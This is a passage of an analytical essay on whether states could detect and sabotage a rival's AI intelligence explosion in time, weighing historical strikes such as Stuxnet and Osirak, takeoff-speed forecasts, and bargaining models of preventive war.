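With enough preparation, a government can attack a rival's AI programme within hours of deciding to, but the most discreet methods take years to prepare. An attack rarely ends the programme for good, because the owner can repair or rebuild what it has lost. The delay it causes varies greatly.

### From espionage to air strikes

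Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the options as a ladder of escalation, starting with spying on the rival's laboratories. Next comes covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders spoil the work so that the next model turns out worse than its developers hoped. Then come cyberattacks that openly disable a data centre or its power supply, physical strikes on the same targets, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Delaney's list for IAPS also includes killing researchers and using nuclear weapons, though he thinks China would be far less likely to use the harsher methods than the milder ones.

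The table gives rough values for a state with capable spies and armed forces.

| Action | Preparation | Time to take effect once ordered | Chance that the rival notices | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Months to years | Causes no delay by itself | Low to moderate | Low |
| Covert sabotage | Often years | Weeks to months | Low at first, then rising | Low to moderate |
| Open cyberattack | Months to years | Minutes to days | Near certain, though the attacker may stay unknown | Moderate |
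| Conventional strike | Days to weeks with suitable forces, otherwise years | Hours | Certain | Very high between nuclear powers |

A conventional strike needs the least preparation because it uses bombers and missiles that a state buys for other reasons and can quickly turn on any new target within their reach. Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in early March 2026, soon after the war with the United States began (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A data centre deep inside China or the United States would be much harder to hit than a commercial building across the Gulf. The defender also cannot tell from radar whether a long-range missile carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and so might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear war.

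Covert sabotage depends on access to one particular site. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at its Natanz plant. K1 Project's *Cyber-warfare slows down Iran’s nuclear program* summarises reporting by the journalist David Sanger, who traced the American and Israeli operation behind Stuxnet to 2006. The centrifuges broke more than three years later, in late 2009 or early 2010.

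Ralph Langner, a security expert who analysed Stuxnet, estimated that well over half of its development cost went into hiding the attack (quoted in Schneier, 2013, *More on Stuxnet*). An attacker who did not mind being noticed could have skipped much of that work, but Iran would have known sooner that it needed to defend itself.

Access to an AI laboratory may also be harder to keep than access to a centrifuge plant. Developers change their software constantly and replace their chips every few years, so a route into the network may stop working within months. A state that sabotages a laboratory through its best source of intelligence may lose that source, and with it the ability to tell how much damage it has done.

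Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect states to prepare early. They argue that military cyber commands need little excuse to develop attacks on a rival's data centres, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of their job even in quiet times. Preparing early uses up none of the warning time. If a state began looking for access only once it had evidence of an intelligence explosion, and needed as long as the makers of Stuxnet did, most of the forecast takeoffs would be over before it was ready. It would then have to choose between a strike that risked war and doing nothing.

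### How much time past attacks bought

Experts can disagree about how long an attack delayed a programme even when they know what it damaged. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) found in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the peak number, but that the plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly over the same months. Iranian centrifuges often broke even without sabotage, and the plant's design allowed workers to replace them quickly.

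Officials in the Obama administration estimated that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years. A more cautious report from Albright's institute, quoted in Iran Times, concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but not the build-up of low-enriched uranium. These judgements are partly compatible, because a plant can grow more slowly than planned and still produce more each month.

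Ivanka Barzashka of King's College London argued that the Stuxnet attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could then fix (Physics Today, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program*, 2013). Iran had more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels after Stuxnet was discovered, though it might have done so anyway. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyberattacks are harder to carry out, and easier to defend against, than most people assume.

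Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor within minutes, but how much it delayed an Iraqi bomb is disputed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the raid set off a new, secret weapons programme. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriching uranium, which was slower but easier to hide. By a common estimate, its nuclear staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme. Defenders of the raid can therefore credit it with a ten-year delay, while critics can say that it turned a vague ambition into a serious effort that Israel could no longer watch.

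The American and Israeli strikes on Iran in June 2025 produced estimates ranging from months to years:

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| President Trump, June 2025 | Nuclear programme "obliterated" |
| Early report by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| Director of the CIA, June 2025 | Key facilities destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | A delay of one to two years, probably closer to two |
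| US intelligence, as reported in May 2026 | 9–12 months needed to build a bomb, up from 3–6 before the strikes |

The figures in the last row, from JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), imply a delay of about six months, comparing the midpoints of the ranges. They measure how soon Iran could build one weapon. Rebuilding everything the bombs destroyed would take much longer, which explains some of the disagreement.

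Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that this estimate was unchanged after two more months of war in 2026, although Israel had hit several significant nuclear sites. Most of the new attacks were on ordinary military targets, and Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium had probably survived the earlier ones. While Iran had that material, bombing more buildings could add only a limited delay.

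The actual pause has lasted longer than six months. In October 2026, sixteen months after the June strikes, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) head Rafael Grossi said his inspectors had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran hasn’t tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). An estimate of how fast a state could rebuild does not predict whether it will try, and Iran may have feared that new construction would lead to more strikes.

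The attackers also lost much of their view of the programme. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The IAEA does not know exactly where another enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). A strike on an AI programme might likewise gain the attacker some months but lengthen the detection lag the next time.

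### What an attacker could destroy, and what would survive

AI programmes are in some ways easier to damage than nuclear ones. The chips for the largest training runs sit in a few buildings, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as building on the surface and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get into an underground site.

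Chips are also hard to replace. A few factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all the best ones, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block the supply for months or years. A blockade alone would do little to stop an intelligence explosion driven by software, because the chips already in place would keep running. It would matter mainly after a strike, when the victim needed replacements.

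The Amazon strikes are rare evidence of the effects of bombing data centres. Haranas reports that six months later Amazon still could not restore its Bahrain operation or recover the data stored in one of its three zones in the Emirates. Most customers, however, resumed work far sooner in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

An AI developer would find it harder to move, because few other sites would have enough suitable chips to spare. But its model weights fit on ordinary storage devices, and its researchers would still know the methods they had used. Like Iran's surviving uranium, surviving weights would save the developer from repeating the most expensive work. A very secretive project might keep its weights in one place to prevent theft, and could then lose them all in one attack.

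A strike that destroys a company's chips would do more harm to its research during an intelligence explosion than a year earlier. Human researchers can keep thinking while they wait for new chips, but a company that has automated its research loses its researchers along with the chips they run on.

The delay would depend heavily on how many chips survived. Suppose software efficiency was doubling every 11 days, as in the middle case of Davidson and Houlden's forecast, and would have kept up that pace. Suppose also that research slows in proportion to the chips lost, which is a pessimistic assumption for the developer. If the developer loses half its chips, the next doubling takes 22 days, after which the remaining chips can run as many AI researchers as before the attack. If it loses nine-tenths, each doubling takes 110 days and recovery takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year. The attacker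 would therefore gain very little by destroying half the chips, and finding nearly all of them would be difficult if the developer had spread them over many sites.

### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that a state could count on sabotage succeeding. The victim could rebuild its data centres or move training elsewhere, and new methods might let it train across many sites. A cyberattack alone might not stop the programme. The risk of retaliation could also deter an attacker with so little confidence in the result. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even a cyberattack could carry a risk of nuclear war.

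Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's projects are highly vulnerable. They cite exposed buildings, a fragile chip supply and very lax security at most laboratories. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and effort away from staying ahead. On this view, the threat of sabotage slows a rival even if no sabotage occurs. They also expect an intelligence explosion to take months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it.

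Their reply does not explain how an attacker would deal with copied weights, so their case is strongest before the rival has trained an AI that can do the research. Wildeford and Delaney rely partly on dispersed training and hardened sites that developers would still have to build, so both sides could be right about different years.

Delaney later put numbers on the argument. He imagined the United States in the lead and China trying to stop it, and estimated three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

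| Condition | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying them gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the chance that this rivalry slows AI by at least six months. This differs from the chance that an attack would work. The second probability, 60%, covers both China's willingness to act and its success, so if China had a 75% chance of trying, for example, four out of five attempts would have to succeed. The first two conditions together have a probability of 42%, which is closer to the chance that an attack happens and causes the delay, whether or not the Americans then give in.

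The numbers are personal judgements, and the conditions affect one another. Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. He also mentions that China could cause delay more easily by claiming, truthfully or not, to have hidden malicious code in an American model. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work.

A six-month delay would let a rival three months behind overtake the leader, but the former leader would then have the same reason to attack. Delaney therefore expects a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would probably also accept limits on its own AI, because attacking while racing ahead would likely provoke American escalation.

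## Adding up the intervals

A state can act in time only if detection and response together take less time than the rival needs to put its AI programme beyond reach. The table below gives three cases, in weeks, which are illustrations and not forecasts. The last workable moments come from forecasts of takeoff, the detection lags come from what outsiders can observe, and the response times come from how long governments took to act in past strikes.

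| | Fast case | Middle case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last workable moment | 6 | 39 | 156 |
| Detection lag | 4 | 10 | 26 |
| Usable warning time | 2 | 29 | 130 |
| Response time | 8 | 16 | 26 |
| Margin | −6 | +13 | +104 |

In the middle case, outside action can still work up to nine months (39 weeks) after the explosion starts. The other state finds out after ten weeks, which leaves it 29 weeks. It spends 13 of them verifying the evidence and deciding, about as long as the Americans spent on the Syrian reactor, and three more carrying out the attack. It finishes in week 26, with 13 weeks to spare.

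In the fast case, the state finds out after four weeks, which probably requires a spy already inside the laboratory. It then responds in half the time, but still finishes in week 12, six weeks too late. Even if it knew from the first day, it would be two weeks late. A government with its options ready might just finish in time. If it took one week to decide and could strike within hours, it would finish in week 5.

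In the slow case, the state takes six months to notice and another six to respond, which leaves it two years. If both steps took twice as long, it would still have one year left.

The middle case depends most on good intelligence. If the state has no source inside the laboratory and finds out after 30 weeks instead of 10, only 9 weeks of usable warning time remain. The response still takes 16 weeks, so the margin falls from plus 13 weeks to minus 7. The margin reaches zero at a detection lag of 23 weeks. A week of slow detection reduces the margin as much as a week of cabinet argument, but a government can shorten its own arguments, while its rival is working to avoid detection.

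The 39-week figure is the least certain number in the middle case, because the takeoff forecasts include no estimate of when outside action would stop working. If the rival had copied its weights and spread its computing over many sites by week 17, the same attack would come nine weeks too late. If the rival had done both before it automated its research, no attack on the programme could come in time, however quickly the other state noticed.

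### When the acceleration becomes visible

A state could easily have a detection lag of 30 weeks if it waited for its rival's progress to speed up visibly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly progress might accelerate once AI does all the research. It starts from a recent estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Based on data from three fields of AI research, it calculates that each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

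The early months of that calculation would worry a foreign intelligence service most. The first doubling takes as long as doublings do now, so for about 20 weeks the rival's software would improve at roughly its old pace. The second doubling ends around week 34. An analyst who could measure both perfectly would see that the second took a quarter less time than the first, which could have several ordinary causes. The last five doublings together take less than five months, and the middle case is already lost by week 34.

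The estimate is uncertain. In two of the three fields, the 90% range for r, the returns to research, extends below 1, where progress would slow down rather than speed up. Chan and colleagues also leave out any shortage of chips or data. In Davidson and Houlden's model, by contrast, progress jumps to about eight times its old speed as soon as AI takes over the research. Outsiders might notice such a jump sooner, but they would have less time left when they did.

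*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which most of the progress also comes late. AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field, and its capability reaches the halfway point only after about 15 months. A state that recognised the explosion at halfway would have 13 weeks left, so the middle case's 16-week response would be too slow even if action could still work on the last day. The 18-month figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as an illustration.

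Disbelief could cause the same delay. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, so a government could receive an accurate report in week 10 but not begin to act on it until week 30.

### Why a safe delay may not stay safe

Gan's paper, which is mainly about an agreement between two states to pause AI development, contains a formal version of the time budget. The leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly resumes, the time the leader takes to detect the cheating plus the time it takes to restart its own research must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up.

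A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. That is longer than the original six-month gap because the follower has been learning largely from the leader, and has less to learn as it gets closer. But both states keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can move faster. After one year it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. So inspectors certain to detect cheating within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

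For a state that needs 26 weeks to detect and respond, as in the middle case, the margin would shrink as follows:

| When the follower starts cheating | Catch-up time (weeks) | Margin (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 52 | +26 |
| After one year | 37 | +11 |
| After two years | 25 | −1 |

If the follower had as many chips as the leader from the start, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and the 26-week response would finish about seven weeks too late even if it began on the first day.

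Restarting research is much easier than attacking another state, so a real attacker might need longer. But Gan's deadline may be too strict, because a state that falls behind has not necessarily lost. In the same model, a leader that waits out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first. The deadline makes sense only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

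### The chance of being too late

The middle case leaves 13 weeks to spare, but a government would not know it was in the middle case. Suppose its best guess for the last workable moment is week 39, with an 80% chance that the true moment falls between about week 10 and week 152. Suppose also that the time follows a *lognormal distribution*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The moment is then as likely to come before half the best guess as after twice the best guess. This distribution suits a quantity that cannot be negative and on which forecasters differ by multiples.

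Detection and response again take 26 weeks together, so action comes too late if the last workable moment falls before week 26. To find the probability, one first needs the spread of the curve. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the middle. Here it extends by a factor of 3.9 each way, which makes one standard deviation 1.06 on the logarithmic scale. The next step is to measure how far 26 weeks lies from the median:

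ln(26 ÷ 39) ÷ 1.06 = −0.38

Twenty-six weeks is 0.38 standard deviations below the median, and about 35% of a bell curve lies below that point. A government whose best guess was that it had three months to spare would still be too late about one time in three.

| Detection plus response | Chance of being too late |
|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 10% |
| 13 weeks | 15% |
| 26 weeks | 35% |
| 46 weeks | 56% |

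The last row combines the 30-week detection lag with the 16-week response. Only the ratio of the state's detection and response time to the length of the rival's explosion matters, so a state that halves its time gains as much as if the explosion took twice as long. Uncertainty about detection and response time has little effect. If they had a two-in-three chance of taking between 13 and 52 weeks, independent of the explosion's speed, the 35% would rise only to 37%.

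The 39 weeks and the width of the range are assumptions, but published forecasts give a similar answer if the last workable moment falls halfway to superintelligence. In that case, a state that needs 26 weeks is too late if superintelligence takes less than a year. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, gives a 30% chance of superintelligence arriving that quickly, and Davidson and Houlden's model gives about 20%, though they count from different starting points. The halfway point is also a guess, and the forecasters do not put much trust in their own models of takeoff speed. Lifland's colleague Kokotajlo calls the intelligence explosion a very poorly understood phenomenon, and trusts the project's model less on how fast takeoff will be than on when it will begin.

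### Days, months or years

Hendrycks has argued that an intelligence explosion "would likely take months and be discernible and disruptable through sabotage". This combines three claims, about how long the takeoff would last, how long it would take to detect, and how late sabotage could still work. David Abecassis challenges all three in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025).

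Hendrycks and Khoja say Abecassis argues that the explosion could be over in days to weeks. Abecassis gives no such figure, and writes only that others find it plausible that the explosion would be too fast for rivals to identify and answer. The main argument also holds at slower speeds. A state that waits until AI is doing the research has waited as long as it could. By then, AI that writes software on its own, which most people consider acceptable, may be only a short step from a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Abecassis thinks rivals could not in practice watch closely enough or react fast enough to stop that step.

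Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would end the programme. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but even unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks and air strikes never halted development. If the attack in the middle case delayed the rival by six months, the last workable moment would move from week 39 to week 65. The attacker would then have to find out what had survived and might need to attack again, against a rival that now expected it.

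Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. The forecasts support this. Even Davidson and Houlden, whose model allows for very fast explosions, give only about a 10% chance of ten years' progress within four months. Chan and colleagues say training runs can take three months or more, which also makes a transition of days or weeks unlikely unless the developer could keep improving a model it had already trained.

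But a range of "months to years" includes cases where rivals could respond in time and cases where they could not. If superintelligence took six months, a state that needed 26 weeks would finish just as it arrived, probably well after the last point at which a response could work. If it took two years, the same state would probably have time to spare. Hendrycks and Khoja do not say how long detection and response would take, so they have not shown that rivals would have enough time. They also warn that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage shortly after starting machine-speed research, which fits poorly with their confidence that others could step in.

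As a fallback, they suggest that inspections could help states commit to earlier limits with wider safety margins if automated research turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as the trigger for sabotage. Abecassis also wants to draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

Delaney's argument for IAPS adds an upper limit on the length of takeoff, because if takeoff is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. If it is too fast, China may not notice in time. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would fall between these extremes and probably give China time to notice and respond.

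The lower limit in the time budget is detection time plus response time, which is 26 weeks with the middle case's intelligence and 46 with poorer intelligence. The upper limit depends on how large the leader's advantage becomes. Wildeford and Delaney argued that if AI keeps improving without sudden jumps, no country may gain a large lead. An accelerating takeoff can still widen a small lead, but on Chan and colleagues' numbers this would happen late. If a rival follows the same path three months behind, the leader is less than one doubling ahead in the early months. By month 17 it is nearly four doublings ahead, or almost a year and a half of software progress at today's pace. If the path were much flatter, the same three months might never matter much, and the state with 104 weeks to spare in the slow case might have no decisive advantage to prevent.

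Good espionage helps at both limits, because a state that can read the leader's records learns of the explosion early and may also be able to steal the weights. If Chinese laboratories are as hard to penetrate as Arnold believes, Delaney's middle range may therefore be wider for China than for the United States.

If takeoff took days, its speed would settle the matter, because no government could respond in time. Across the months-to-years range that most forecasts support, Abecassis, Hendrycks and Khoja disagree more about the detection lag than about speed. Hendrycks expects rivals to be able to see an intelligence explosion while they can still disrupt it, and Abecassis does not. Within that range, a better forecast of takeoff speed would not settle the disagreement unless it ruled out everything shorter than about two years. Evidence about how soon outsiders could recognise automated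 research would help more, provided that the rival's programme was still vulnerable when they did.

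## How a short interval changes the decision to attack

A government that thinks its rival is two years from a decisive advantage can wait for better evidence before it decides whether to attack. If it thinks it has two months, it may not be able to wait, because an attack might no longer work by the time it is sure. In either case it could also try to make a deal. War is so destructive that both sides should prefer a deal, but a fast shift in power can make one impossible.

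### Why a deal might fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from agreeing on a settlement that both would prefer to war. Such a settlement exists as long as war is costly. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each side 10. The stronger state can then expect to gain 50 from war and the weaker 30, so any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting.

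He found two convincing answers. The first is that leaders know their own strength better than their rivals do, and have reason to hide or exaggerate it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, many Russians thought little of Japan's armed forces. Japan's leaders could not correct them by saying their forces were strong, because Russia would have had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI developer would have a similar problem, since a convincing demonstration of what its AI could do might also help a rival copy it or defend against it.

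The second answer is the *commitment problem*, which is that a state cannot guarantee it will keep its promises later. A state on the verge of superintelligence might promise to share the benefits and respect everyone's independence. Its leaders may be sincere, but once they hold a decisive advantage, nobody can make them keep the promise, and their successors may not want to keep it.

In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect an attack. This problem can arise even when both states agree about who is stronger and each knows exactly what the other wants. More accurate intelligence about a rival's AI would therefore not remove it.

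Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong for them. Russia could have promised not to endanger Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, by pushing too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have been tempted to do so anyway, so Germany could not have relied on the promise. This fear made Germany's leaders much more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

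Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to superintelligence. The risk of losing trade and allies gives a state some reason to keep an ordinary treaty, but a state with a decisive advantage could ignore such penalties. Delaney points out that other states would find a rival's superintelligence acceptable if the rival could guarantee not to dominate them, because they could share in the new wealth, which would be far better than risking nuclear war.

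### Why the speed of the shift matters

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause both preventive and preemptive wars. To keep the peace, a rising state must offer its adversary at least as much as the adversary could gain by fighting now. It can make concessions while it is still weak, but its promises about later years are credible only if it will still want to keep them then. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the *bargaining surplus*, which is everything there is to divide minus what the two states could secure by fighting.

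An invented example, using Powell's assumptions, shows why an interval of months affects the decision to attack differently from an interval of years. Two equally strong states compete over benefits worth 100 a year. War would permanently destroy a fifth of these benefits and give the rest to the winner. A state that fights now has an even chance of getting 80 a year, so its expected benefit is 40 a year.

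If a state waits until its rival is certain to win, it will get only 20 a year. The rival could then take everything by force, but the war would destroy benefits worth 20 a year, so the rival would rather concede that much. Until then, the rival can offer all of the benefits. Suppose the rival's chance of winning rises steadily, and both states value each year's benefits 5% less than the previous year's. The table converts everything into an equivalent constant amount per year.

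| Time until the rival is certain to win | Most the other state can get by waiting | What it can expect from fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22 | 40 |
| 2 years | 28 | 40 |
| 6 years | 41 | 40 |
| 10 years | 52 | 40 |

If the shift in power takes six years, the rising state can offer just enough to keep the peace by giving up nearly everything in the meantime, but no offer is large enough if the shift takes six months.

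How much a war would destroy matters as much as how quickly the rival would become dominant. In this example, if war destroyed more than a third of the benefits, waiting would be better even if the rival became dominant overnight. A nuclear war would probably destroy far more than that. The commitment problem is therefore most dangerous when a government believes it can keep the fighting limited. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that an adversary of the United States might believe this about an attack on data centres and chip factories, and might accept the risk of escalation to avoid permanent insecurity.

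Fearon also describes how a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others gain some too. A state leading in AI could share its technology or slow down, but it would have to do so before it became dominant, while the other state could still respond if the leader cheated.

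### What secrecy adds

Powell's model treats the shift in power as outside both states' control, as when one economy grows faster than the other. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments that a government chooses to make. If the adversary can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the government from making it, and peace holds. If the adversary can't see it, the government may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the result when it is too late to stop. The adversary knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the government is building anything.

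A state can therefore become a target even if it is building nothing, because it cannot prove that. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

An intelligence explosion would be a chosen investment of this kind. MAIM resembles the transparent case, in which states hold back because they expect rivals to notice and respond. The harder automated research is to observe, the more the situation resembles the secret case.

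More transparency should usually help, but Delaney warns that a government might become more willing to attack if it learned how far ahead its rival was.

### How much evidence a state would demand

A small model shows how a shortage of time lowers the standard of evidence. A state suspects that its rival has started an intelligence explosion, and must choose between attacking now and waiting until it knows for certain. The model uses five quantities:

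- *p* is the probability that the explosion is real.
- *L* is the loss the state suffers if the rival succeeds.
- *C* is the cost of attacking, including the risk of retaliation.
- *s* is the chance that an attack works.
- *m* is the chance that action is still possible after waiting for certainty.

If the state attacks now, it pays C whether or not the suspicion is correct. If the explosion is real and the attack fails, it also suffers L:

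expected loss from attacking now = C + p(1 − s)L

If it waits and the suspicion turns out to be false, it loses nothing. If the explosion is real, the state can still attack with probability m, on the same terms as before. Otherwise it suffers L:

expected loss from waiting = p[m(C + (1 − s)L) + (1 − m)L]

An attack is worth considering only if the loss it can be expected to prevent, sL, is greater than its cost. If so, attacking now beats waiting when

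p > C ÷ [sL(1 − m) + mC]

For example, let L be 20 and s be 50%, so that sL is 10, and let C be 3. The cost would be 3 if, for instance, an attack carried a 15% risk of a war as bad as losing to the rival, and no other costs. The probability at which attacking becomes the better choice then depends on m:

| Chance that action is still possible after waiting (m) | Probability needed to attack now | Chance that an attack at that point would be a mistake |
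|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 81% | 19% |
| 50% | 46% | 54% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% |

If the state loses nothing by waiting, it should attack only when it is certain. If waiting leaves an even chance of being too late, it should attack on a suspicion that is more likely false than true. The state is no more aggressive in the bottom row than in the top one, and its losses from attacking are no lower. It attacks on weaker evidence only because it has less time.

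The time budget's middle case falls between the second and third rows. With the uncertainty assumed there, an attack in week 13 has an 85% chance of being in time, and an attack in week 26, after 13 weeks of checking and debate, has a 65% chance. Waiting therefore keeps about 76% of the original chance, and the state should attack once it is about 65% sure.

The model makes waiting look better than it is by assuming that waiting brings certainty and that a later attack would work as well as an early one. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that even inside access might not bring certainty, and the rival could use the time to spread out its computing. But the model also leaves out a reason to wait, which is that a mistaken attack could harm the attacker more than a justified one. A state that bombed an innocent rival might lose allies and make an enemy of a government that had posed no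 threat.

The model also assumes that a real explosion leads to the full loss, which people dispute. Delaney thinks a state that alone developed superintelligence would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive advantage. In a comment on the essay, a reader who had studied the question put the chance under 10%. If the chance is 50%, L falls from 20 to 10, and with m at 50% the state would need to be 75% sure before attacking. If the chance is 10%, sL is 1, less than the cost of 3, so the state should not attack even if it is certain that the explosion is real.

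Finally, the state in the model can only attack or wait. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, analyses a third choice, limited containment short of war. A rising state that means harm has less to gain from pretending to be friendly if the declining state contains it anyway. Friendly behaviour then becomes better evidence of good intentions, and can persuade the declining state not to attack even when the shift in power is large. But the rising state needs time to show how it behaves, and a takeoff lasting months would leave little time for that, so containment would do more good if it began years before the takeoff.

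### Ample time, little time and no time

When a state has ample time, m is close to 100% and waiting is the best choice. The state can look for a second source, talk to its rival and let its own officials argue against an attack. The slow case, with two years to spare, is one example. Another is most of the American debate about China's bomb, when Robert Johnson had time to work out what an attack would achieve.

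A state with little time may attack on suspicion alone. Every week of checking improves the evidence but makes an attack less likely to work, and at some point waiting another week may do more harm than good. If the state believes a deadline is near, the quality of the evidence may hardly affect when it attacks. That belief lowers the standard of evidence just as much when it is mistaken.

In the fast case, too little time is left to act once the evidence arrives. An attack would still have the same downsides but would achieve almost nothing, so a state that learned of the explosion would have no reason to attack the programme. The danger is instead that a state might attack before there is any evidence, for example by bombing data centres because of what a rival might do in them later, since only acting that early could prevent the outcome.

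For such an early attack, p is the chance that an explosion will happen. A state that put this at 5% for the coming year would expect an attack to prevent a loss of only 0.5 and cause a loss of 3, so it would not attack. It might make the same choice every year until the explosion was over. But if the rival announced that it would automate its research within months, p could pass 30% before the automation began. A very fast takeoff could therefore make war less likely during the explosion and more likely beforehand. A state that rejects an early attack has to find ways to cope with an explosion that comes without warning.

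Analysts in the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether the greatest risk comes from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. In the model, ambiguity and speed make each other worse. Ambiguity keeps p well short of certainty, which does no harm while there is time to wait, but a fast race reduces m. That reduction would not lead to mistaken attacks if everyone could see what was happening.

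### Fear on both sides

The rival in this model does nothing to protect itself, but a real one would know that others might attack. Each side may then consider striking only because it thinks the other is about to, and the more one side fears a strike, the more reason the other has to fear one. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

Fearon illustrates a harsher version with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because a gunslinger who is killed cannot punish the other for breaking the promise.

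A state that leads in AI and expects an attack might speed up development by skipping safety checks or giving its researchers every available chip. It might also copy its models' weights to more sites, or strike first at the bases or networks from which it expects the attack to come.

Either response could bring on the attack it was meant to avoid. Suppose the other state thinks there is a 40% chance that an intelligence explosion is under way, and a 90% chance that it can still act if it waits for certainty. It would need to be 81% sure to attack now, so it waits. The leader, afraid of sabotage, then moves its weights to secret sites, which reduces the other state's chance of being able to act later to 50%. The other state now needs to be only 46% sure to attack. Its analysts notice the secrecy, take it as a sign of an intelligence explosion and raise their estimate to 50%. Attacking is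 now the better choice, even though the leader may have only been protecting itself.

There are good reasons to doubt that fear alone would start a war. In 1989, Powell argued that Schelling's spiral could not occur between rational adversaries. Fearon adds that if each state prefers peace as long as the other stays peaceful, they should be able to resolve the problem by talking.

In Fearon's model, the first-strike advantage has to be very large before it rules out every stable agreement. Suppose each side would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 30% if the other did, a difference of 40 percentage points. If war costs each side the equivalent of 10 points, the combined cost of 20 is smaller than that difference, so under any agreement at least one side would do better by attacking. If war costs each side 30 points, some agreements are stable.

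Fearon finds no sign that European leaders in July 1914 thought the advantage of striking first made war unavoidable, even though they had extreme views about its value. They had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage more often makes other disputes harder to settle, because fewer agreements are safe for both sides.

That history is less reassuring for an intelligence explosion. The advantage of acting first would be new and might grow every month, so neither side could point to years of peace under the same conditions. Talking would also help less if neither side could verify the other's claims about its software.

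### Whether the two sides want the same thing

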